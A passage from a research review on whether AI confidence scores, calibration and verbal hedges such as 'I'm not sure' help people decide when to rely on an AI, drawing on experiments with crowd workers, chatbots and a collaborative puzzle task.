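Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits results from other experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe one that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

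Hemmer and colleagues (2023) used an AI's confidence to divide up image classification without asking people to interpret it. For each image, the AI predicted how confident a person would be. It classified the image itself if its own confidence was higher and otherwise left it to a person. Together, people and the AI were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. An AI's confidence can therefore be useful for dividing up work, but people who only see a score have to decide for themselves which cases to leave to the AI.

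Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people a better chance of doing this by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 crowd workers judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and score were right 89% of the time. On the law school questions, seeing the AI's answer and score made people about 20% more accurate than working alone. On the book reviews the gain was only about 2%, probably because the AI was seldom right about the reviews that people found difficult.

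*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that numerical confidence can improve performance. But no participant saw the AI's answers without the scores. People may have improved just because they had a second opinion, so the experiment can't show what the scores added.

The study can show what explanations add to a score. For the beer and book reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, they were short written arguments. None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People relied on the AI more in both cases, as we would expect if the explanations reassured them. On the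 book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more careful when the AI was unsure. When its confidence was below a threshold (about 89% for the reviews), the display showed the case for the AI's second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often on these answers, but, as in the income experiment, their final accuracy did not significantly improve. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 below the threshold, compared with 24 of the 25 above it.

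Of 409 written descriptions of how participants had worked with the AI, 22% mentioned its confidence, though others may have used it without saying so. Only 24 people described a definite cut-off, such as accepting the AI's answer when it was more than 85% confident. The average cut-off was 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews. When a question has two possible answers, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer if it is more likely to be right than one's own. People working alone were right about 82% of the time on the beer reviews, so a cut-off of 83% was a good choice. By the same reasoning, the workers in the income experiment, who were right 65% of the time, should have begun to favour the AI when its confidence was well below 80%.

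A fixed cut-off for the model's confidence doesn't account for people being surer of some answers than others. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that AI help benefited people mainly when they were unsure and the model's confidence was high.

### Confidence scores when people know the AI's accuracy

Confidence scores may matter less to people who already know how often the AI is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested this with 1,224 people who predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person judged two rounds of 20 cases. They made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, gave a final answer, and estimated the chance that the AI was right.

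The researchers varied the AI's stated accuracy on earlier data (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy in the first round (55% or 95%), and its confidence scores (all between 0.5 and 0.8, or all between 0.8 and 1). People learned the observed accuracy only at the end of the first round. In the second round everyone saw the same 20 predictions, 16 of them right, so the groups differed only in what they had learned about the AI and in the scores they saw.

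The table gives the effects that Rechkemmer and Yin report for the second round. Each figure is a Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | High rather than low confidence scores | High rather than low stated accuracy | High rather than low observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
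| Perceived accuracy | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement rate | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch rate | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

People noticed the confidence scores, which had the largest effect on perceived accuracy. But high scores did not make them follow the AI more often or say that they trusted it more. Observed accuracy had by far the strongest effect on both reliance and stated trust. Even in the first round, before people knew the AI's results, the effect of confidence on reliance was small and uncertain.

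People also discounted the scores heavily. Among those whose AI was right 55% of the time in the first round, high scores raised perceived accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, although the midpoints of the two score ranges are 25 points apart. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow the AI only when its perceived accuracy passes some threshold. If so, a 7-point rise would leave most of their decisions unchanged. The question format may also have inflated the effect on perceived accuracy. People saw a score between 0 and 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale, so they may have anchored on the score.

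Another possibility is that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the AI's opinion. This would often be sensible. Someone who knows that an AI got 19 of the last 20 cases right has little reason to follow it less because its scores are all below 0.8, since the scores are probably too low. But 20 cases are a small sample, and Rechkemmer and Yin think people gave them too much weight. In the second round the AI was right 80% of the time, whether people had seen it get 55% or 95% right in the first.

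These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the two experiments compared different things. Each worker in the income experiment saw scores from 50% to 100% and could use them to tell safer predictions from riskier ones. Each person in the speed-dating experiment saw only high scores or only low ones. Rechkemmer and Yin found that people did not follow a generally confident AI more, but they did not test whether people distinguish between its more and less confident answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes Rechkemmer and Yin's result as showing that confidence had minimal impact on trust. That is true of people's behavior and reported trust, but it omits the clear effect on perceived accuracy.

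### Whether calibrating the scores changes what people do

Nizri and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a predicted chance of rain, and rated how likely they were to cancel. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance that the borrower would repay it, and could then change their rating. They won or lost up to ten cents on each loan. Everyone went through 20 cases, learned the outcome of each, and rated their trust in the model.

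Some participants saw the raw probabilities from a neural network, which had average calibration errors of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. Others saw calibrated probabilities, with errors below 1 point. Calibrating the probabilities barely changed participants' trust or how strongly their actions correlated with the model's predictions.

This is not very surprising, because the calibration method adjusted the probabilities without reversing their order. Correlation measures how closely actions rise and fall with predictions, not whether people act at the right level. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70% will follow the forecasts just as closely if every forecast is 9 points too high, but will cancel too many picnics. Nizri and colleagues measured trust and correlation, so their results don't show whether calibration led to better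 decisions.

They also tested a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. According to the theory, people give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value that other researchers had fitted to US respondents, people treat 90% as if it were 79% and 10% as if it were 17%. For people to treat a true 90% chance as 90%, a system would have to display about 97%. Nizri and colleagues applied an approximate version of this correction to the calibrated probabilities. In both experiments, people's actions followed the corrected predictions more closely than the uncorrected ones, whether or not those were calibrated. Their trust ratings did not change significantly.

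The correction deliberately makes the displayed numbers wrong. It may help people who weigh probabilities as the theory predicts, but it will mislead anyone who takes the numbers at face value. More extreme numbers might also strengthen the correlation without improving decisions. One group saw similarly corrected probabilities, but the researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. This group followed the predictions less closely and gave the lowest trust ratings, so its members evidently took some account of whether the predictions came true, as people should if they treat scores as evidence.

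*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports a clearer benefit. In its experiment, 130 people did better at an image-sorting task with a calibrated model than with one that was always highly confident. But the models also differed in discrimination, because scores that are always high can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores and highlights on chatbot answers

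Most of these experiments used AIs built for one narrow task, but Bo, Wan and Anderson studied an LLM in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They compared ways to reduce overreliance on its advice about law school questions and numerical estimates. The methods included a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Warren and colleagues report that highlighting the uncertain parts of the text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more of the right answers. This caution improves decisions only if the errors people avoid outweigh the right answers they reject.

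General warnings that an AI can make mistakes are easier to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. A confidence score could help people tell good answers from bad ones, which a warning that appears on every answer can't do.

In a paper published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues tested confidence scores and other signs of accuracy on a much larger scale. They showed 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Some saw a percentage (85% or 30%) below the answer, some saw a label or speech bubble giving high or low confidence, and some saw icons for the chatbot's sources, with or without a sentence expressing more or less confidence. A control group saw only the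 answer.

On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They noticed the difference, but it hardly affected their judgement, and even the low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale. The format of the confidence signal made no significant difference to these ratings. People also barely distinguished right answers, which they rated at 3.77, from wrong ones, which they rated at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, its correctness greatly affected their trust, and the type of indicator no longer did.

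Part of the reason may be that people had no decision to make. They looked at one screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated it, with no answer to give and no money at stake. The experiment can therefore show whether people notice confidence signals, but not whether they rely on them or make better decisions with them.

People may also disagree about what a score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One said that if a chatbot was very confident, it must already have checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. The score reassured her, even though the chatbot might not have checked.

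In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often looked online or reviewed the sources it gave.

### What the pooled evidence shows

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether displayed confidence made a difference across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Overall, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in units of standard deviation) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

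Results did not differ significantly with and without displayed confidence. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, people with AI help scored −0.12 when they saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they didn't. Compared with people working alone, they scored 0.59 with confidence displayed and 0.66 without it. Confidence scores therefore looked slightly helpful on the first measure and slightly unhelpful on the second, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

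Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may want to give less attention to confidence displays. But their analysis doesn't show that scores have no effect. It compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the researchers had not preregistered confidence as a factor. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.12 runs from −0.31 to 0.07, which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a slight gain. The studies also ended in June 2023, so they provide little evidence about people using today's chatbots.

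The relative ability of people and AI mattered much more. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This is consistent with the income experiment, in which the AI was better than the workers and showing its confidence did not improve their final answers.

The analysis also groups all confidence displays together, regardless of how informative they were. AI A and AI B from the first section would both count as showing their confidence, though only B's reports were useful to the engineer. In Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment, people's gains also depended on the discrimination of the AI's confidence ratings.

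## Whether hedging reduces overreliance

Confidence scores changed what people thought of an answer more than what they did with it. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is less precise than a score, but it is harder to overlook because it is part of the answer. Steyvers and colleagues showed that such phrases lower perceived accuracy. To reduce overreliance, hedges must also lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers, ideally without rejecting more of its right ones.

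### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment in September 2023 with 404 American crowd workers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory and that a search engine didn't answer immediately. Everyone could look things up. One group of 114 worked without an AI, while the other three groups saw answers, with links to sources, attributed to a fictional search engine called AI System A. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were right and four wrong.

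For 104 people, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For 92 others, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the remaining 94, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedged answers were chosen at random, and the rest of the text was the same for everyone, so people could only be reacting to the hedge and not to new reasons for doubt.

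The table gives averages over all eight questions, hedged and unhedged together.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

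The group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group with plain answers on all four measures, but the group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any of them.

With first-person hedges, people's accuracy rose by 8.9 points, while their agreement with the AI fell by only 6.1. On yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right half the time, those figures imply that agreement fell by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and rose by about 3 when it was right. This calculation is rough because the percentages are estimates from separate statistical models. But it fits Kim and colleagues' separate analysis of right and wrong answers, which found that people in the first-person group overruled more of the AI's wrong answers and accepted its right ones as often as before.

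The hedges were random, so they must have worked by making people think again or look elsewhere, which some participants said they did. The yes-or-no format also helped, because anyone who rejected a wrong "yes" was left with the right answer.

Access to the AI's plain answers lowered people's accuracy from 74.2% to 63.9%. On questions the AI got right, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, but on those it got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%. People also took longer with the plain answers, averaging 2.13 minutes per question compared with 1.57 without the AI. First-person hedges undid most of the harm, but this AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, and a more accurate one would do less harm for hedges to undo.

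### What people thought the hedges meant

About 90% of the people who saw hedges said afterwards that they had noticed them. Kim and colleagues asked the two groups that saw hedges, 186 people in all, when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Most of them (102) thought the AI could not answer the question, for example because it had found no answer, had found conflicting sources or had not understood what it found. Ten thought the question itself was hard, and five thought the AI wanted them to check for themselves. Three guessed that a program added a warning whenever a certainty score fell below a set level.

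A few participants thought the AI hedged for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as seeming more human, protecting its credibility, avoiding liability or complying with a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who takes a hedge for legal cover has no reason to doubt that answer more than any other. Most participants, however, treated hedges as evidence about the AI's competence. They were wrong about these particular hedges, but they could not have learned this from the experiment.

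Participants also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). This may be why only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

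Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant. A designer choosing between "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear" can be fairly confident that the first will make people less keen on the product, but not that it will reduce agreement more.

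### Why accounts of this experiment disagree

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say that hedging in the medical experiment made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. That contradicts the statistically significant rise in accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, but it matches another comparison from the same experiment. Within the first-person group, people were right on 73.6% of the questions with unhedged answers and 75.7% of those with hedged answers, a difference that was not significant. In the impersonal group, the figures were 69.4% and 70.3%.

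Both results can be true if hedges on some answers made people more careful with all of them. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the group that saw first-person hedges reached the right answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within the first-person group misses this effect, because the hedges had already changed how people treated the unhedged answers. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no sign of the effect, reaching the right answer 32.8% of the time when the AI was wrong and did not hedge.

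The extra care may also be due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, with four wrong answers each, and Kim and colleagues reported no test of this difference. Still, the comparison between groups is more useful to a company deciding whether its chatbot should hedge at all, because it includes every effect of the hedges. The comparison within a group shows only whether a hedge on one answer improves the decision about that answer.

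### When an untargeted hedge pays

That narrower comparison can still show how the value of a hedge depends on the AI's accuracy. The table splits people's final accuracy by whether the AI was right and whether it hedged.

| Final answers that were right | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
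| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Let g be the gain on wrong answers, l the loss on right ones and q the share of answers that the AI gets right. If hedges fall at random, they improve accuracy overall when (1 − q)g is greater than ql, which means when

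q < g / (g + l)

For first-person hedges, this gives a limit of 8.4/11.4, or about 74%. If a model is right more often than that, random hedges cause more wrong answers than they prevent. For impersonal hedges, the gain is 15.2 points and the loss is 11.7, so the limit is about 57%. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were right 79% of the time on average, above both limits.

These limits are only an illustration. They come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and they assume that people would react the same way to hedges from a more accurate AI. The comparison between groups also showed no loss when the AI's answers were right. If hedging really does no harm in those cases, it helps at any level of accuracy, although the benefit shrinks as errors become rarer.

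The formula also weights both kinds of mistake equally. In medicine, following a wrong answer may be much worse than doubting a right one. If it is three times as bad, the gain counts three times as much, and the limits rise to about 89% for first-person hedges and 80% for impersonal ones.

The hedges that chatbots use without being asked are only weakly related to whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports such hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Using them to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

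If an AI hedges its wrong answers about twice as often as its right ones, the limit for first-person hedges rises from 74% to about 86%. The benefit would still be tiny. Suppose such an AI gives 1,000 answers, gets 800 right, and hedges on about 49 of the 200 errors and 89 of the right answers. If the hedges had the same effects as in the medical experiment, people would gain about four right answers and lose nearly three. The hedges would have little effect, good or bad, mainly because three quarters of the errors don't have one.

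Models were especially poor at signaling uncertainty when a question left out necessary context, such as what it referred to. A model that answers such a question has to guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, these answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, yet the models hedged the errors about as often as their errors on complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers stated the model's assumptions or noted that context was missing.

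### Hedges placed on errors

Guesses of this kind also caused errors in an experiment that Poelitz and colleagues published in September 2026. It used recordings of a puzzle for two partners. The Helper, a person, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The Worker, an AI, sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, and has to place the ones the Helper describes. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the Worker may place the wrong one and report that it has done the job. The Helper can't see the Worker's board, so they have no way to notice the mistake.

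The 210 participants, all UK residents, read recorded exchanges up to one of the Worker's messages and played the Helper. They rated how likely the Worker was to have placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Their choice had no effect on the game, so the experiment measured what people say they would do.

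Participants were in five groups of 41 to 43. The first saw the Worker's original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the Helper's words. The second also saw a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed. The third saw the description and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves, but never on a right one, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. The fourth saw the same descriptions, with hedges wherever the model's uncertainty was high. The fifth saw the original messages and the Worker's board.

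| Average for the whole group | Original message | Description | Description, hedges on errors only | Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | Original message, board visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong moves | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% | 30.1% |
| Accepted right moves | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| How confident the Worker sounded (0 to 100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

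People who saw the original messages accepted right and wrong moves equally often, so they could not tell them apart. Adding descriptions and perfectly placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%. The descriptions alone lowered it by 21 points and the hedges lowered it by another 21, so the hedges account for only half of the drop. The descriptions let people compare the piece they had asked for with the piece they got, without making the Worker sound any less sure.

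With perfect hedges, people accepted 73.7% of right moves, down from 78.6%, but the drop was not significant. People given both descriptions and hedges distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

A real system has no labels showing which of its moves are wrong. For the fourth group, Poelitz and colleagues therefore asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one and calculated how widely the probabilities were spread. They added a hedge when the spread exceeded a fixed level, roughly that of four equally likely pieces. Compared with descriptions alone, acceptance fell by about 7 points for wrong moves and by more than 18 for right ones. Neither change was statistically significant, but the larger drop was for right moves, whereas a hedge is meant to reduce acceptance of wrong ones.

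These hedges did more harm than good by the break-even formula. They gained 6.9 points on wrong moves and lost 18.5 on right ones, so they would help overall only if the AI were right less than 27% of the time, and it was right on about 36% of the moves in this experiment. The formula slightly overstates the harm, because someone who doubts a right move may only ask the Worker to explain, which does less harm than a wrong piece.

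The hedges based on the model's uncertainty carried almost no information about which moves were wrong. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well. The probability the model assigned to its chosen piece had an AUC of 0.65 over the full set of recorded moves, but 0.50, which is chance level, on the moves in the experiment, which came from the first two puzzles of each session. Hedges based on a better signal might have helped.

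Further tests by Poelitz and colleagues show why the model's uncertainty missed so many errors. When instructions went from very specific to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the model spread its probabilities much more widely, as it should. But when there were similar pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the spread hardly changed. The model often picked the wrong look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it would have had in the right piece. A person might notice that two pieces fit the description and hesitate between them.

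The spread of probabilities did not predict errors much better for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4.1, the model in the recordings. AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across the three models. If each model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge on 57 to 68% of its wrong moves but also on 41 to 48% of its right ones.

By default, the models hedged on fewer than 1% of instructions. GPT-4.1 asked a question instead on 3.5% of instructions, and GPT-5 did so on 16.7%. When the board was shown as a picture, GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the recorded Worker had made a mistake as on other turns (22.3% against 11.1%). There was no clear difference when the board was given as text. A good question helps more than a hedge could because the Helper can then clarify which piece they meant.

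### Errors without a hedge

Hedging on some answers could make the others look safer than they are, so the table shows acceptance separately for moves with and without a hedge. The baseline in each row is how often the group that saw only descriptions accepted the same moves.

| | Description only | Description and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges on errors only** | | |
| Wrong moves with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
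| Wrong moves without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Right moves, none with a hedge | 79% | 74% |
| **Hedges from the model's uncertainty** | | |
| Wrong moves with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong moves without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right moves with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Right moves without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. The rise was small and not statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if people took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the move was right. That inference would be a mistake here because the hedges were nearly random, though it would be sensible with a system whose hedges were well placed.

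Across the four comparisons, acceptance of unhedged errors fell in two, stayed about the same in one and rose in one. When hedges appeared only on errors, people became less likely to accept even the unhedged errors (37% against 51%). In the medical experiment, compared with people who never saw a hedge, those who saw first-person hedges overruled more of the unhedged errors, and those who saw impersonal hedges overruled about as many. Occasional hedges seem at least as likely to make people warier in general as to reassure them about unhedged answers.

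Both experiments were short, however, so people had little time to get used to the AI. The reassurance might grow in someone who has used a chatbot for months and has come to expect a warning when it is unsure. The unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* would give that person little protection, because 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong, compared with 64.0% of the hedged ones.

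### Hedged, plain and confident wording

An AI can also strengthen its claims with words such as "definitely" or "obviously", and removing those might reduce overreliance as much as adding a hedge. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested hedged, plain and strengthened wording with 800 crowd workers. Each person saw a picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

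The researchers changed only a few words to make the reasoning sound hedged, neutral or confident. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. An error was reported by 50.4% of people who saw hedged wording, 47.0% who saw neutral wording and 40.5% who saw confident wording. The drop from neutral to confident was statistically significant, while hedging raised the neutral figure by only about three points. At least in this task, avoiding confident wording seems to matter more than adding hedges.

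Confident wording may have produced some of this difference by reducing false alarms. The three rates average 46%, but the average for the flawed explanations was 58%, so the rates evidently include people who reported errors in sound reasoning. However, confident wording had its largest effect on explanations with a missing step, which suggests that it also made people overlook real flaws.

Agreement and trust hardly varied with the wording, and Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny without changing people's attitude to the AI. But the effect on attitudes may have been too small to detect. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed an error rated their agreement 0.78 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 7, than those who missed it. If confident wording makes ten people in 100 miss an error they would otherwise have caught, average agreement should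 rise by about 0.08 points, the same size as the observed difference between hedged and confident wording.

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. The "medium" advice was plain text, and it led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the AI was accurate. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes the same comparison as one between plain advice and advice with added hedges or boosters, which are words that make a claim stronger. The results therefore support leaving out both, but they don't show whether a mild hedge such as "probably" would help.

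That conflicts with the medical experiment, where people did better with first-person hedges than with plain answers. The tasks may explain the difference. A Codenames player who doubts a suggested word still has to find a better one among many. The medical questions were yes-or-no, so participants who doubted a wrong answer could choose the other one, and they could also search the internet. If so, hedges would help most when people can act on their doubts.

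Showing uncertainty does not always make people more cautious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty about different parts of an answer. Showing it for individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time, made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the answer as a whole made them less confident in their own final answers. Perhaps people who see a few words marked as uncertain assume that the rest of the answer is correct, just as they can be falsely reassured when a wrong answer is not hedged.

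### What hedging costs the system

In the medical experiment, first-person hedges had the clearest benefit but also made people less willing to use the AI. Average willingness was 3.25 out of 5 with plain answers, 2.91 with first-person hedges, and 3.36 with impersonal hedges, which was significantly higher than with first-person ones. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers". Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game were also less keen to work again with the less confident agent.

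Yet people's beliefs about the medical AI's ability, honesty and good intentions barely differed, averaging 3.90 with plain answers and 3.86 with first-person hedges. People apparently thought about as well of the AI when it hedged but found it less useful. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because the first-person hedges were frequent, appearing in half of the answers. An AI that hedged less often might put people off less, but the experiment did not vary the frequency.

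People's reduced willingness to use the AI was not obviously a bad thing. This AI was right half the time, and people without it were more accurate and faster, so wanting to use it less was good judgement. The same reaction would be harmful with an AI that was right 95% of the time, especially for people who already trust such systems too little. It also gives developers an awkward incentive, because a company that chose among these three versions by asking users which they would keep using would pick the impersonal hedges or the plain answers and drop the only version that made people significantly more accurate.

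## How the AI's confidence combines with the user's own

People who see an AI's confidence often have an answer of their own, which they hold with more or less confidence. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the sensible rule is to side with whoever is surer, provided both confidences are calibrated and the errors behind them are unrelated. Suppose a person is 70% sure that the answer is "yes" and the AI is 80% sure that it is "no". Under those conditions, the AI's answer has a 63% chance of being right. This is below 80% because the person's disagreement counts against it, but it is still above 50%, so she should switch.

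The rule fails if either confidence is wrong. Someone who feels 85% sure, but is right only 65% of the time when she feels that way, will keep her answer when the same AI disagrees, even though her answer then has only a 32% chance of being right. Calibrating the AI would not prevent this mistake.

### How self-confidence affects reliance

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to find the missing panel in abstract patterns. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. In an exploratory analysis of 206 cases where the student and the AI disagreed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the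 AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether each answer was right.

The students knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they saw no confidence score for its individual answers, so the result shows only the effect of their own confidence. It doesn't show that they used that confidence well. On their own, they were right 37% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average, and rejecting the AI's answer helps only when the AI is wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that self-confidence has a similar effect on whether people hand over a whole task.

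People who overrate themselves are therefore likely to reject too much good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that found this pattern.

### Calibrating the user first

If poorly calibrated self-confidence leads people to rely on AI inappropriately, correcting it might help. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three experiments on predicting people's incomes. In the first, with 94 participants, those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated accepted more of the AI's wrong answers and rejected more of its right ones. Participants who saw the AI's confidence rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong, than those who didn't, and were no more accurate.

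The second experiment tested three ways of calibrating self-confidence, with 241 participants and no AI. Some participants had to say why their answer might be wrong, some could bet on their answers, and some did 20 practice cases with feedback on whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. Giving reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration, but betting had no significant effect. Giving reasons was the most mentally demanding. Participants who got no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than participants in the two improved groups rated theirs.

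In the third experiment, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 did not. All of them then worked with an AI that showed calibrated confidence and was right 75% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, but did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones. Their final answers were more accurate.

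Little of that gain may come from people getting better at comparing their own confidence with the AI's. The feedback session gave them 20 extra cases with the correct answers, so it probably taught them the task as well. Their first answers, before they saw the AI's, were already right 78% of the time, and their final answers were not significantly better. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they were not significantly more accurate than the other group. People who are better at a task will also agree with more of the AI's right answers without relying on it any differently.

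Siding with the surer party also led to errors when the AI's confidence was misleading. Ma and colleagues divided the AI's answers into those where its confidence fitted the result (sure and right, or unsure and wrong) and those where it didn't. The calibrated group made fewer errors on the first kind and more on the second. Calibrating the AI can't remove the second kind. In the set of 20 cases that Ma and colleagues describe for their first experiment, the AI was almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence was still misleading in seven. It was wrong on one of the ten cases where its confidence was high and right on six of the ten where it was low.

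### How the AI's confidence spreads to the user

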